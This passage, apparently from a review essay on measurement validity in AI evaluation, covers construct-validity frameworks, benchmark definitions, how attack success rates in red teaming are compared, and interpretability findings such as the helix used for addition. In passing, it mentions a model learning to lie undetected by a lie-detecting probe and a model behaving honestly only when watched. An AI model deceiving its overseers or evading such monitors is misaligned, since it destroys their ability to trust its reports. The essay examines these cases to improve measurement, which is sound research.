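Economists faced a similar choice and handled it by convention. In the 1930s and 1940s, Simon Kuznets in the United States and James Meade and Richard Stone in Britain built accounts of national income and output. They disagreed about what the accounts were for. Kuznets wanted a measure closer to welfare and argued for leaving out most military spending, while the US Commerce Department counted it. In 1953 the United Nations published a standard System of National Accounts, largely Stone's work, and has revised it several times since.

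Many of its rules are hard to defend from first principles. The accounts include the rent that homeowners would have paid if they had been tenants, but exclude unpaid cooking and cleaning. The economist A. C. Pigou had already noticed that if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, national income falls. Because statisticians all apply the rule anyway, economists with very different theories of growth can argue over the same figures.

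This effort was far more successful than the other two at getting people to use a common measure, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The raw data are largely transactions that already have prices. Statisticians can also compute gross domestic product (GDP) in three ways, from output, income and spending, and since the definitions make the three totals equal, any gap between them reveals an error in the data. By contrast, the definition of self-control doesn't require a questionnaire and a reaction-time task to agree. Most importantly, the rules define what GDP is, whereas patients have depression whether or not a committee has defined it, so a convention for scoring depression can be wrong.

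Even in economics the agreement had limits. The Soviet Union and its allies kept a different system that left out most services, because in their Marxist theory only material production created value. Both systems stayed in use until the communist governments fell or changed course. A convention can also stop serving its purpose. In 2016 Ireland's statistics office reported that the economy had grown by 26% the year before, mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets there on paper. The figure followed the international rules, and Irish statisticians kept publishing GDP, but they added a second measure that removes much of the distortion.

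## The case for one framework of validity

Most attempts to reunite psychology relied on shared constructs or questionnaires. A less demanding idea is to share a way of checking measures while everyone keeps their own constructs and instruments. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers who evaluate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, learn from how social scientists have long measured concepts whose meaning they dispute, such as democracy and ideology. The proposal concerns evaluation, but it extends naturally to interpretability, because anyone who wants to say that a number measures "deception" has to define the word, build something that detects it, and show that the detector matches the definition.

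### From a concept to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is the explicit definition a researcher adopts. Measurement instruments are the procedures that apply this definition, such as classifiers, guidelines for annotators and scoring rules. The measurements are the results of these procedures.

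The main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, a researcher might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then search sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The researcher would then treat the number of times each pattern occurs in an output as an indicator, and the sum of the indicators as the extent of demeaning text, without yet deciding who will do the counting.

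The choice of annotators is part of the measurement instrument. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the relevant patterns, members of the groups concerned bring their own experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. The researcher writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, tries them out, and specifies how to add up the annotations. The annotators then label a sample of outputs. An output that compares women to animals twice and disabled people to objects once gets a measurement of 3. How far these measurements generalise to the whole system depends on how the researcher drew the sample.

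Writing the definition down on its own separates disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument. A disabled person might object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Better annotators won't settle that dispute, because it is about the concept. If a software bug drops one pattern from the sum, the instrument is wrong even though the definition may be fine. A written definition is also easier for people who know nothing about machine learning to argue about than one that exists only in the code.

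Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. For each kind, the table gives their example about demeaning text and an invented example about a probe that its builders present as a lie detector.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Demeaning text | A lie-detecting probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure looks reasonable | A colleague notices that the patterns omit common slurs | A colleague notices that all the training sentences are about geography |
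| Content | Whether the definition covers the concept and the instrument follows the definition | The patterns omit "inspirational" | The training texts contain false statements but no misleading half-truths |
| Convergent | Agreement with validated measures of the same or a similar concept | A classifier for the same patterns gives similar counts | Lies in a pressure test get high scores |
| Discriminant | Difference from measures of other concepts | The counts don't just track hostile tone | The scores don't just track how unusual a sentence is |
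| Hypothesis | Agreement with what people already know | Outputs with high counts draw more complaints | Scores rise when a prompt tells the model to lie |
| Predictive | Prediction of related facts outside the definition | The counts predict whether the prompt mentioned the group | The scores predict whether the model later retracts its statement |
| Consequential | Effects of measuring | A filter suppresses advice for disabled people writing about their own lives | Developers train against the probe, and the model learns to lie undetected |

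People who build probes usually rely on accuracy on labelled examples. Wallach and colleagues discuss the same habit among evaluators and argue that labelled data address only one narrow kind of validity. The table shows what may still need to be shown about a probe with 90% accuracy. Convergent and discriminant validity will be hard to establish in either field, because they require comparison with validated instruments, and few exist.

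The framework also allows a definition to combine behaviour with internal states. A systematized concept must explain how the concept causes, or consists in, observable things, and anyone who has the model can observe its activations. Wallach and colleagues add that an indicator may itself be a latent variable, in which case the researcher must apply the whole framework to it too. One could therefore define a lie as a statement that the model asserts but internally represents as false. The researcher would measure the assertion with a judge and the representation with a probe, and would have to validate both.

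### What benchmark builders leave undefined

Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, come with only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts. The description of the MATH benchmark refers to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's refers to AI's potential contributions to research. People describe both as measures of mathematical reasoning, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

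Bean and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 22% of them (about 98) had no definition of what they measure. Most also lacked the statistical tests for construct validity that psychometricians would consider routine. The share without a proper systematized concept is probably higher, since a definition can be as loose as the ones for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

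Faults in the instrument are a separate problem. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. For one question, the grading accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". They also report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among 11 models when they removed the faulty items, and their chart shows its score rising from 80.9% to 94.6%. But removing 8.8% of the items could raise a score of 80.9% to at most 88.7% (80.9/91.2), even if the model had failed every one of them. Either someone also regraded the remaining answers or the chart is wrong. The item errors are still a good example of a fault that researchers would not have found by debating what "mathematical reasoning" means.

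### When two attack success rates are comparable

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to fulfil. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper, Wallach and colleagues apply the four levels to these rates and work out when two of them can be meaningfully compared.

They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity a study is trying to estimate the estimand. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two rates estimate different quantities.

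Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be comparable and relevant to the claim. Measurement validity requires that each observed rate validly measure its estimand.

Their main example of incoherence is a published study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, both against the same model. For their own attack, the researchers sampled 392 answers to each request, used a classifier to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. For the rival, they sampled a single answer. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

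1 − (1 − p)^392

where p is the chance of success on one try. If p is 1%, the result is 98%. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would therefore score about 98% under one rule and 1% under the other. The 89% and 31% don't establish which attack is better, though they don't establish that the two are equally good either. A fairer comparison would give both attacks 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the number of tries matters by giving a model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without any attack. On 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had a reported success rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is also rough, but it casts doubt on the advantage of the elaborate attacks.

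The measurements can be invalid even when the estimands match. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests are innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues consider only one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of the provider's policy, with seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

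The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. For attacks with one try per request, the expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge's expected reported rates are nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the first model's successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes (the false positive rate, FPR). For the second model, these rates are 90% and 30%. The true success rate can be recovered from them as (observed − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),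 which gives 50% in both cases, but it can't be recovered from the judge's overall accuracy alone. The judge in MASK could likewise be stricter with Grok 2 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it agrees well with hand labels overall.

The same reasoning applies to instruments other than judges that read text. If one team trains a probe on each of a model's 40 layers and reports the best result, while another fixes the layer in advance, the first team has made the same mistake as the study with 392 tries. Likewise, a probe that catches 90% of lies in one model and 76% in another will make the models look different when they lie equally often. The errors and remedies are the same for probes and judges, which strongly supports common rules of evidence.

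However, these rules apply only to work that aims to measure something. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that merely looks for examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Much exploratory interpretability has a similar purpose.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Validity theory includes three influential accounts of construct validity, which Freiesleben (2026) compares in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

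Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of laws and correlations that connects it with other constructs and with observations. A network for honesty might include the predictions that honest models rarely contradict their own beliefs, readily admit ignorance, and resist pressure from users. A test of honesty is valid to the extent that its scores show the predicted relations.

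Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from scores and the uses they make of them. A company that used MASK to decide whether a model may write press statements would need evidence for each step in the argument from the score to that decision. Messick would also include the decision's consequences in that argument.

In Denny Borsboom's 2004 account, a test is valid if the construct it measures exists and differences in that construct cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions for temperature. A test of a model's honesty would meet them only if something in the model were its honesty and affected the score.

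Interpretability has a different role in each account:

| Account | What interpretability contributes | If nobody finds an internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | More measures to place in the network | The test can still be valid if the other relations hold |
| Messick and Kane | Evidence for some steps of some arguments | Only uses that depend on how the answers arise are in trouble |
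| Borsboom | The most direct way to show that the construct exists and affects scores | Validity remains unproven |

On Messick and Kane's account, for example, the claim that a model seldom contradicts itself on press statements may need no evidence from inside the model. The claim that it will stay honest when it can tell that nobody is checking is more likely to need it, because behaviour under observation is weak evidence for that claim. Borsboom's conditions do not vary with the use.

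Freiesleben recommends Cronbach and Meehl's network. He thinks Borsboom's account is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Interpretability could in principle answer this by finding the mechanism, but he describes its results as fragmentary and mostly about narrow topics, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. A defender of Borsboom could instead say that a capability is just the behaviour. That would remove causation from the account, because doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, and would leave something much like a network of correlations.

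Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane tell researchers a lot about justifying conclusions but little about what a construct like reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is a broad capability made up of narrow tasks and related to memory and processing speed. He concedes that the network for language models may differ.

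The argument against Borsboom depends on the current state of interpretability, so it would weaken if researchers found robust mechanisms for complex capabilities. A causal account of validity also has a practical use. According to *Problems in Causation and Validity*, treating a construct as a cause of test responses gives us reason to expect that changing the construct will change the responses, and that the statistical patterns will persist. Developers who retrain a model to be more honest care about both. They can't predict the effects of retraining from a network of correlations in last year's models alone.

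Borsboom objected to networks because few psychological terms have a set of relations that uniquely identifies them. Freiesleben replies that researchers can build much richer networks for AI, because running another benchmark on the same model is far easier than bringing the same people back for another test. Researchers can indeed add benchmarks easily, but independent models are harder to find because many models share methods and training data.

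Some philosophers regard the accounts as complementary: networks supply a test's meaning, arguments justify its use, and causes are added where possible. Researchers who accept this still have to decide whether the lack of a known mechanism counts against a test, and evaluators and interpretability researchers disagree about that.

### Perrier's measurement stack

A more formal approach would start from the mathematics of measurement. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to divide AI systems into five layers, each with its own observables:

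1. the physical layer, with voltages and energy use
2. the systems layer, with delays and throughput
3. the algorithm or model layer, with weights and the structure of the network
4. the task or behaviour layer, with answers and their accuracy
5. the contextual or emergent layer, with properties such as cooperation or alignment with human values

Interpretability works mainly on the third layer and benchmarks on the fourth. Perrier calls a measurement direct if it can be read off, like energy use or the value of a weight, and derived if it must be inferred, like a capability from success rates. He takes the distinction from Norman Campbell but uses it much more loosely, since a known law connects mass and volume with density, while no known law connects success rates with capability. Direct measurements don't solve the problem either because, as Perrier notes, a model's raw weights may reveal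 little about what it can do.

He proposes that every measurement claim come with four declarations: the things measured and the relations between them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the changes to the numbers that would preserve their meaning. For MASK, the first three could be ten models ordered by how often they lie, the numbers from 0 to 1, and the lie rate. The fourth answers Stevens's question about scale types, so anyone who says one model is twice as honest as another would have to defend a ratio scale openly.

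Perrier also suggests defining an AI observable as a measurable function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the system. The function is measurable if, for any range of numbers, the observer can tell whether the system's state produces a number in that range. This condition might exclude vague talk of "understanding" until someone specifies a procedure, but it doesn't make a measure valid. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". That definition would be precise enough to qualify as an observable, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of safety.

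Little of the programme exists yet. Perrier outlines it in an extended abstract and promises a fuller treatment. He says a theory should explain how measurements on different layers combine, but he gives no rule for combining them. He also does not prove a theorem about AI systems or construct a scale for any of their contested properties. For a unified science, the missing rule matters most because it would have to connect activations on the third layer with behaviour on the fourth.

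### The Stanford programme

Researchers at Stanford have gone further in making psychometrics a working discipline for AI. Besides the roadmap, Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo have written a textbook, and Stanford offers a graduate course in which students develop a new measurement approach or analysis as their final project.

The roadmap treats a human exam and an AI benchmark as the same kind of data, a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. Truong and colleagues distinguish static measurement, which takes ability as fixed, from dynamic measurement, which tracks it over time. They describe the simplest static task, filling in missing entries of the table, as largely solved. On AIR-Bench, which has 4,985 questions, choosing each question based on the previous answers gave 95% reliability after about 31 questions. This is a large practical gain, but a reliable score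 can still be misleading if the benchmark is invalid.

They leave out safety evaluation and red teaming, arguing that the correct response there depends on context and values, which raises qualitatively different questions of validity. This boundary is hard to maintain, since AIR-Bench is itself a safety benchmark. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) is broader and includes a chapter on red teaming that covers the argument about attack success rates.

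The textbook doesn't cover model internals, however. In the 2025 version, Truong and Koyejo say they regard models as "black boxes that produce responses to items", and they call the study of internal representations a complementary but distinct line of inquiry. In the June 2026 edition, they move validity to the opening chapter but devote no chapter to what happens inside a model.

This gap is odd given the standard they adopt. The 2026 edition requires, as Borsboom does, that a construct exist and cause the responses. It also warns that responses alone can't reveal the network around a construct, because substantively different structures can produce the same data. For instance, correlated scores may come from one shared ability or from separate skills directly associated with one another. To address this, Truong and Koyejo propose accumulating several kinds of evidence. Looking inside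 the model would be an obvious addition. The problem they describe also counts against Freiesleben's hope that a rich enough network of scores will settle what a construct means.

Truong and Koyejo's methods could accommodate measurements from interpretability. An entry in the table may be any number from 0 to 1, including the probability that a model gives to a word, so it could also be the output of a probe. The 2025 version also explains the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. Truong and Koyejo list only behavioural methods, such as multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers, but one could measure both honesty and sycophancy with a pressure test, a questionnaire and a probe. If the instruments work, the honesty probe should agree more with the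 honesty pressure test than with the sycophancy probe. The opposite result would suggest that the scores depend more on the method than on the trait, as in the study of RDoC's measures.

### Whether so broad a framework rules anything out

A framework that accommodates annotators, attacks and probes may be so permissive that it constrains none of them. Wallach and colleagues give this worry some support. They admit that they cannot say definitively how much evidence makes a measure "sufficiently valid", only that higher stakes should require more. When two measures disagree, they usually conclude that the definition, the instrument or both may be at fault. RDoC's matrix had a similar weakness.

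But the framework does rule out some conclusions. Under it, the rates of 89% and 31% don't show that one attack is better than the other. The roughly 98 benchmarks without a definition can't support a claim of validity either, because there is nothing to check them against. Both judgments hold under all three accounts of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) adds that the wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the justification must be. A high score on textbook linear algebra questions is nearly enough to support a claim about answering such questions, but far from enough to support one about mathematical reasoning. Similarly, accuracy on new examples may justify saying that a probe separates two sets of texts, but calling it a lie detector requires most of the seven kinds of evidence in the table.

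Researchers can still avoid the framework's constraints by narrowing the definition of what they measure. If honesty means not contradicting one's neutral answers on MASK, then MASK measures honesty almost by definition. This is fine as long as the conclusion is equally narrow, and a written definition makes a broader conclusion easier to notice. But the framework constrains a field only if reviewers and readers use it to reject claims.

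More seriously, none of the framework's seven kinds of evidence includes a direct test of whether the concept is a quantity, so Michell's objection applies. The measure of demeaning text, for example, adds up comparisons with animals and with objects as though each were worth one unit. Wallach and colleagues ask, under content validity, whether such a sum fits the theory of the concept, but they don't require the kind of experiment that Luce and Tukey made possible. A lie rate and a probe score could therefore both pass every check even if there were no way to convert one into the other.

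## The case for treating interpretability as evaluation

A shared framework of validity lets researchers use evidence from inside a model but does not require them to. Some researchers think it should, because a score means little until one knows what produced it. Two models might both score 90% on a logic test, one by working through the premises and the other by picking up cues in the wording. Rewording the questions would probably lower only the second model's score. Lee and colleagues start from this kind of contrast to argue that interpretability belongs inside evaluation. Educational testers accepted a version of this argument long before language models existed.

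### How an answer came about

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, list five sources of evidence for validity: the test's content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Wallach and colleagues' list of seven kinds of validity does not include response processes as a separate kind.

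*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines response process evidence as evidence that the mechanisms behind the answers match the processes assumed in interpreting the score. For example, if pupils can answer the questions in a reading test without reading the passage, their scores don't measure reading comprehension, however well those scores correlate with school grades. Testers collect this evidence from people by asking them to think aloud, tracking their eyes or timing their answers.

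Lin calls the main danger for language models "mechanistic substitution", meaning that a model reaches the expected answer by a different process from the one the test assumes. He compares it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's posture. One of his examples is a faux pas test, which asks whether a character who said something hurtful knew that it would hurt. Llama 2 70B did better on it than people and GPT-4, but did poorly on most related tests. It was biased towards saying that characters didn't know, and it kept saying so when researchers rewrote the stories to imply that they did. GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It gave no definite answer when asked whether the character knew, but it answered correctly when asked which was more likely.

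In both cases the researchers worked out the response process by changing the questions, so they needed no access to the models' internals, but they did have to suspect a particular habit first. Asking a model how it reached its answer is unreliable because, as *Pando* (2026) notes, several studies have found that models' written reasoning can misrepresent the computation behind their answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends behavioural methods for closed models and adds ablation (disabling parts of the model) where researchers have the weights. Ablation supports stronger conclusions about which mechanisms contributed to an answer.

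Researchers seldom collect such evidence. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) discusses language models that classify texts for social scientists, much as the judge in MASK classifies statements. One validation framework for this work requires the closest equivalent of response process evidence, yet this is the weakest class of evidence in the literature.

### Models as experimental subjects

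Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and its scores have their usual meaning only for that population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Their formal requirement is measurement invariance:

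F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait, g is a group of respondents, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation holds when respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If it doesn't hold between people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait, if models have it at all, works differently in the two groups.

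A model's average score on a personality test may be similar to people's, but that is poor evidence that the human trait applies to the model. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If half of a trait's items are reverse-scored, a model that answered 5 to every item would average exactly 3, which is within that range.

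Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI, and they point out that AI developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can intervene directly on the subject. They can give a model the same exam again with the answer options reordered, and it won't remember the first attempt. They can also train all the models on the test task beforehand, so that differences in familiarity matter less. These interventions change a model's input or training, but the same reasoning extends to its internal computation. Researchers can switch off one component, ask the same question again, and attribute any change in the answer to that component, which nobody can do cleanly with a person.

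Such experiments also partly avoid a problem that Sühr and colleagues leave open: nobody knows what population of models to calibrate a test on. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pretrained ones. An intervention can establish a cause in a single model, although researchers would still need to test others to find out how far the result generalises.

### Repair, detection and prediction

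Lee and colleagues describe three ways in which interpretability could serve as evaluation, each of which makes its own demand on the evidence.

The most practical argument is that interpretability can help researchers repair models. A benchmark can show that a model fails, but it usually can't locate the cause. In a study of knee X-rays, researchers used a network that first predicts medical concepts and then bases its diagnosis on them, and its performance improved considerably when experts corrected the concepts. This worked because the researchers had built the network around concepts that doctors chose. With ordinary language models, repair depends on claims such as "this feature makes the model refuse", which Lee and colleagues require to be falsifiable. Many of these claims do badly in tests because changing the feature alters several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar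 inputs, or works no better than changing another feature.

Interpretability could also detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that models could often get the answer from only one of the two sentences, because the datasets contained telltale wording. A later study found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily use that shortcut. A flaw in a test therefore doesn't show how a particular model passes it, which is a good reason to examine the model's process. Lee and colleagues ask that such findings be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and on new kinds of input.

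*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) attempts this kind of detection with two models that had to produce the field names in a database. One learned with the database's schema and the other without it. The model without the schema got 93.5% of field names right, and the two models differed by only 5 percentage points in standard accuracy. On a mechanistic test, a set of rules about their internal processing, the pass rates were 76% and 59%, a gap of 17 points. This test separated the models better, but a model that lacked the intended algorithm still passed it more than half the time. One of the rules also counts spread-out computation as a failure, which isn't obviously a fault.

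The most ambitious use of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave before testing it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose activations entangle gender with profession. Researchers who found this could predict that the model would mistranslate sentences about female doctors, then write a test to check. To make the prediction falsifiable, they would have to commit in advance to a specific quantity, such as the angle between the activations for gender and those for profession.

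The argument depends on interpretability meeting these standards, and Lee and colleagues don't think it does yet. They rate four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. They rate probes as clearly reproducible and concept-based networks as clearly falsifiable. Sparse autoencoders, whose features can change with the training data, fail on reproducibility. They rate none of the four as clearly predictive.

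### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) use a model's internals to evaluate benchmarks. They chose ten abilities, largely from a theory of human intelligence: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, commonsense and causal reasoning, recall from a passage, recall of stored knowledge, and understanding of relationships between entities. A language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers each labeled 50 of the questions by the ability required, and chose the intended label 92.2% of the time.

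The next step is to find the weights that a model uses for each ability. Let L be the model's error on one set of questions and θ a single weight. The importance of that weight is

|∂L/∂θ × θ|

This estimates how much the error would change if θ became zero. Kim and colleagues ranked the weights in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word's activations separately, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They did not change the attention layers, which carry information between words. When they also zeroed attention weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to around 10%, and the model's text became incoherent. When they zeroed only feed-forward weights, the model stayed fluent but made mistakes, such as answering 12,000 minutes to a question whose answer was 200.

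They repeated the procedure for each ability and ran the damaged models on ten benchmarks. The ability impact score is

(original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance score)

For example, if a model falls from 65% to 61% on a test where guessing would give 25%, the impact is 4/40, or 0.10. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ability one would expect | Its impact | Largest impacts |
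|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Stored knowledge 0.091, relationships 0.087 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning 0.069, deductive reasoning 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning 0.064, spatial reasoning 0.056 |
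| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Stored knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial and temporal reasoning, both 0.094 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Several | – | Relationships 0.328, commonsense reasoning 0.273 |

The expected ability ranked near the top for only one of the first five benchmarks, and commonsense reasoning tied for last on CommonsenseQA. The other four benchmarks are ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MBPP (basic programming). ARC-Challenge depended most on analogical reasoning, at 0.040. MBPP depended on all ten abilities about equally, from 0.092 to 0.132. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on mixtures of abilities and that their names are a poor guide to the mixture.

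I would trust that general conclusion more than the individual numbers, which don't all agree. The accuracies published for recall from a passage imply an impact of 0.049 on GSM8K, but the matrix of results gives 0.072. On NQ-Open they imply 0.33, but the matrix gives 0.088. The main results also lack a control that sets the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero. Without it, the large impacts on HumanEval might mean that programming needs many abilities, as Kim and colleagues think, or that almost any damage to the model ruins the programs it writes.

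They also report that removing an irrelevant ability can improve performance. The largest such effect was −0.0098, for stored knowledge on LogiQA, which is at most about five of the benchmark's 651 test questions.

Finally, they compared Llama's profiles with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The similarity averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take as broad agreement because every value was above 0.5. But with their formula, two sets of ten random numbers rescaled in the same way would typically score above 0.8, so the comparison doesn't show that the models share a profile.

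### How language models add

Addition is one of the few abilities whose mechanism researchers understand in fair detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the activations for a number a are close to a fixed linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each value of T places the number on a circle that repeats after T steps. The circles and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix.

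Suppose the model has to add 27 and 35. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, 27 is seven tenths of the way round and 35 is five tenths. Adding the two turns gives 1.2, which is the same position as 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle that repeats every 100 steps, 0.27 and 0.35 make 0.62. The number 162 would be in the same place as 62 on all four circles, but the straight line separates them. The trigonometry comes in because the position of a sum follows from the positions of its parts:

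cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In GPT-J, attention layers from roughly 9 to 14 bring the two helices together at the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a sum, replaced the model's activations for that number with the helix for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the original activations in full and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms. Removing the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing the activations entirely. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

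The accuracy scores already cover every sum in the range, so more testing there would add little. The mechanism adds information about how the answers arise. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, whereas one with a general algorithm would be, even if no human adds that way. Evidence of a helix in all three models suggests that the 21-point gap between Pythia and Llama is not simply the difference between memorising and calculating. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, which is a reason for caution about larger numbers. The mechanism also suggests that if GPT-J uses the ten-step circle correctly but gets the coarser quantities wrong, its wrong answers should often be off by a multiple of ten.

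A mechanism can also explain why a model fails. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had already learned a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The networks still did badly on new problems until further training removed the answers they had memorised earlier. A low score before then would have understated what they had learned.

The account of addition is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components mainly in GPT-J, and another team attributes arithmetic in the same three models to a collection of heuristics in particular neurons. The evidence that the models use a helix is stronger than the evidence that a single algorithm performs all of the addition.

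### Narrow mechanisms and broad constructs

Explaining addition doesn't answer Freiesleben's complaint that interpretability has mostly explained narrow topics. He would want to see robust links between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that makes up a capability like reasoning, which is far from addition. Even within arithmetic, the helix did worse at multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

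Benchmark Profiling already covers broad abilities, but it does not explain them. It identifies weights that matter for answering deduction questions without showing how the model uses them to deduce.

An evaluator often needs much less than a full explanation of how a model works. To challenge the claim that a logic benchmark measures reasoning, it's enough to show that a model gets many of the answers from cues in the wording. Current methods can sometimes establish a narrow finding like this. It would weaken the score as evidence that the model reasons, though it wouldn't prove that the model can't, since a network can contain both a shortcut and a general method. For now, interpretability is less able to support broad claims than to discredit them. Someone who explained how a model does twenty narrow tasks would still have to show that those mechanisms work together on a new problem,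 and nobody has done this for reasoning.

### Labels that come from behaviour

A different objection is that internal evidence may not be independent of behaviour. Kim and colleagues found the "deductive reasoning" weights by giving the model questions that were meant to require deduction. The volunteers confirmed that the questions seem to people to require it, but this doesn't show that the model deduces its answers. If the model relies on wording instead, the weights labelled "deductive reasoning" will be the ones that process wording. The label therefore depends on assuming that the model uses deduction, which is what response process evidence is supposed to establish.

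Lee and colleagues illustrate how this can mislead with a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish. The model has learned from texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one of its neurons makes it choose the masculine "el". On those texts, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron's activity equally well, so the data can't show which is right. The choice matters because the neuron is evidence of bias if it infers "male" from "doctor", but not if it only registers that the person is a man.

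The example also suggests the remedy, which is to test the label on inputs where the two readings predict different activity. If the neuron is active for a male nurse and inactive for a female doctor, "male" is the better label. The researcher still needs suitable inputs, but the label implies a prediction about them that could turn out to be false.

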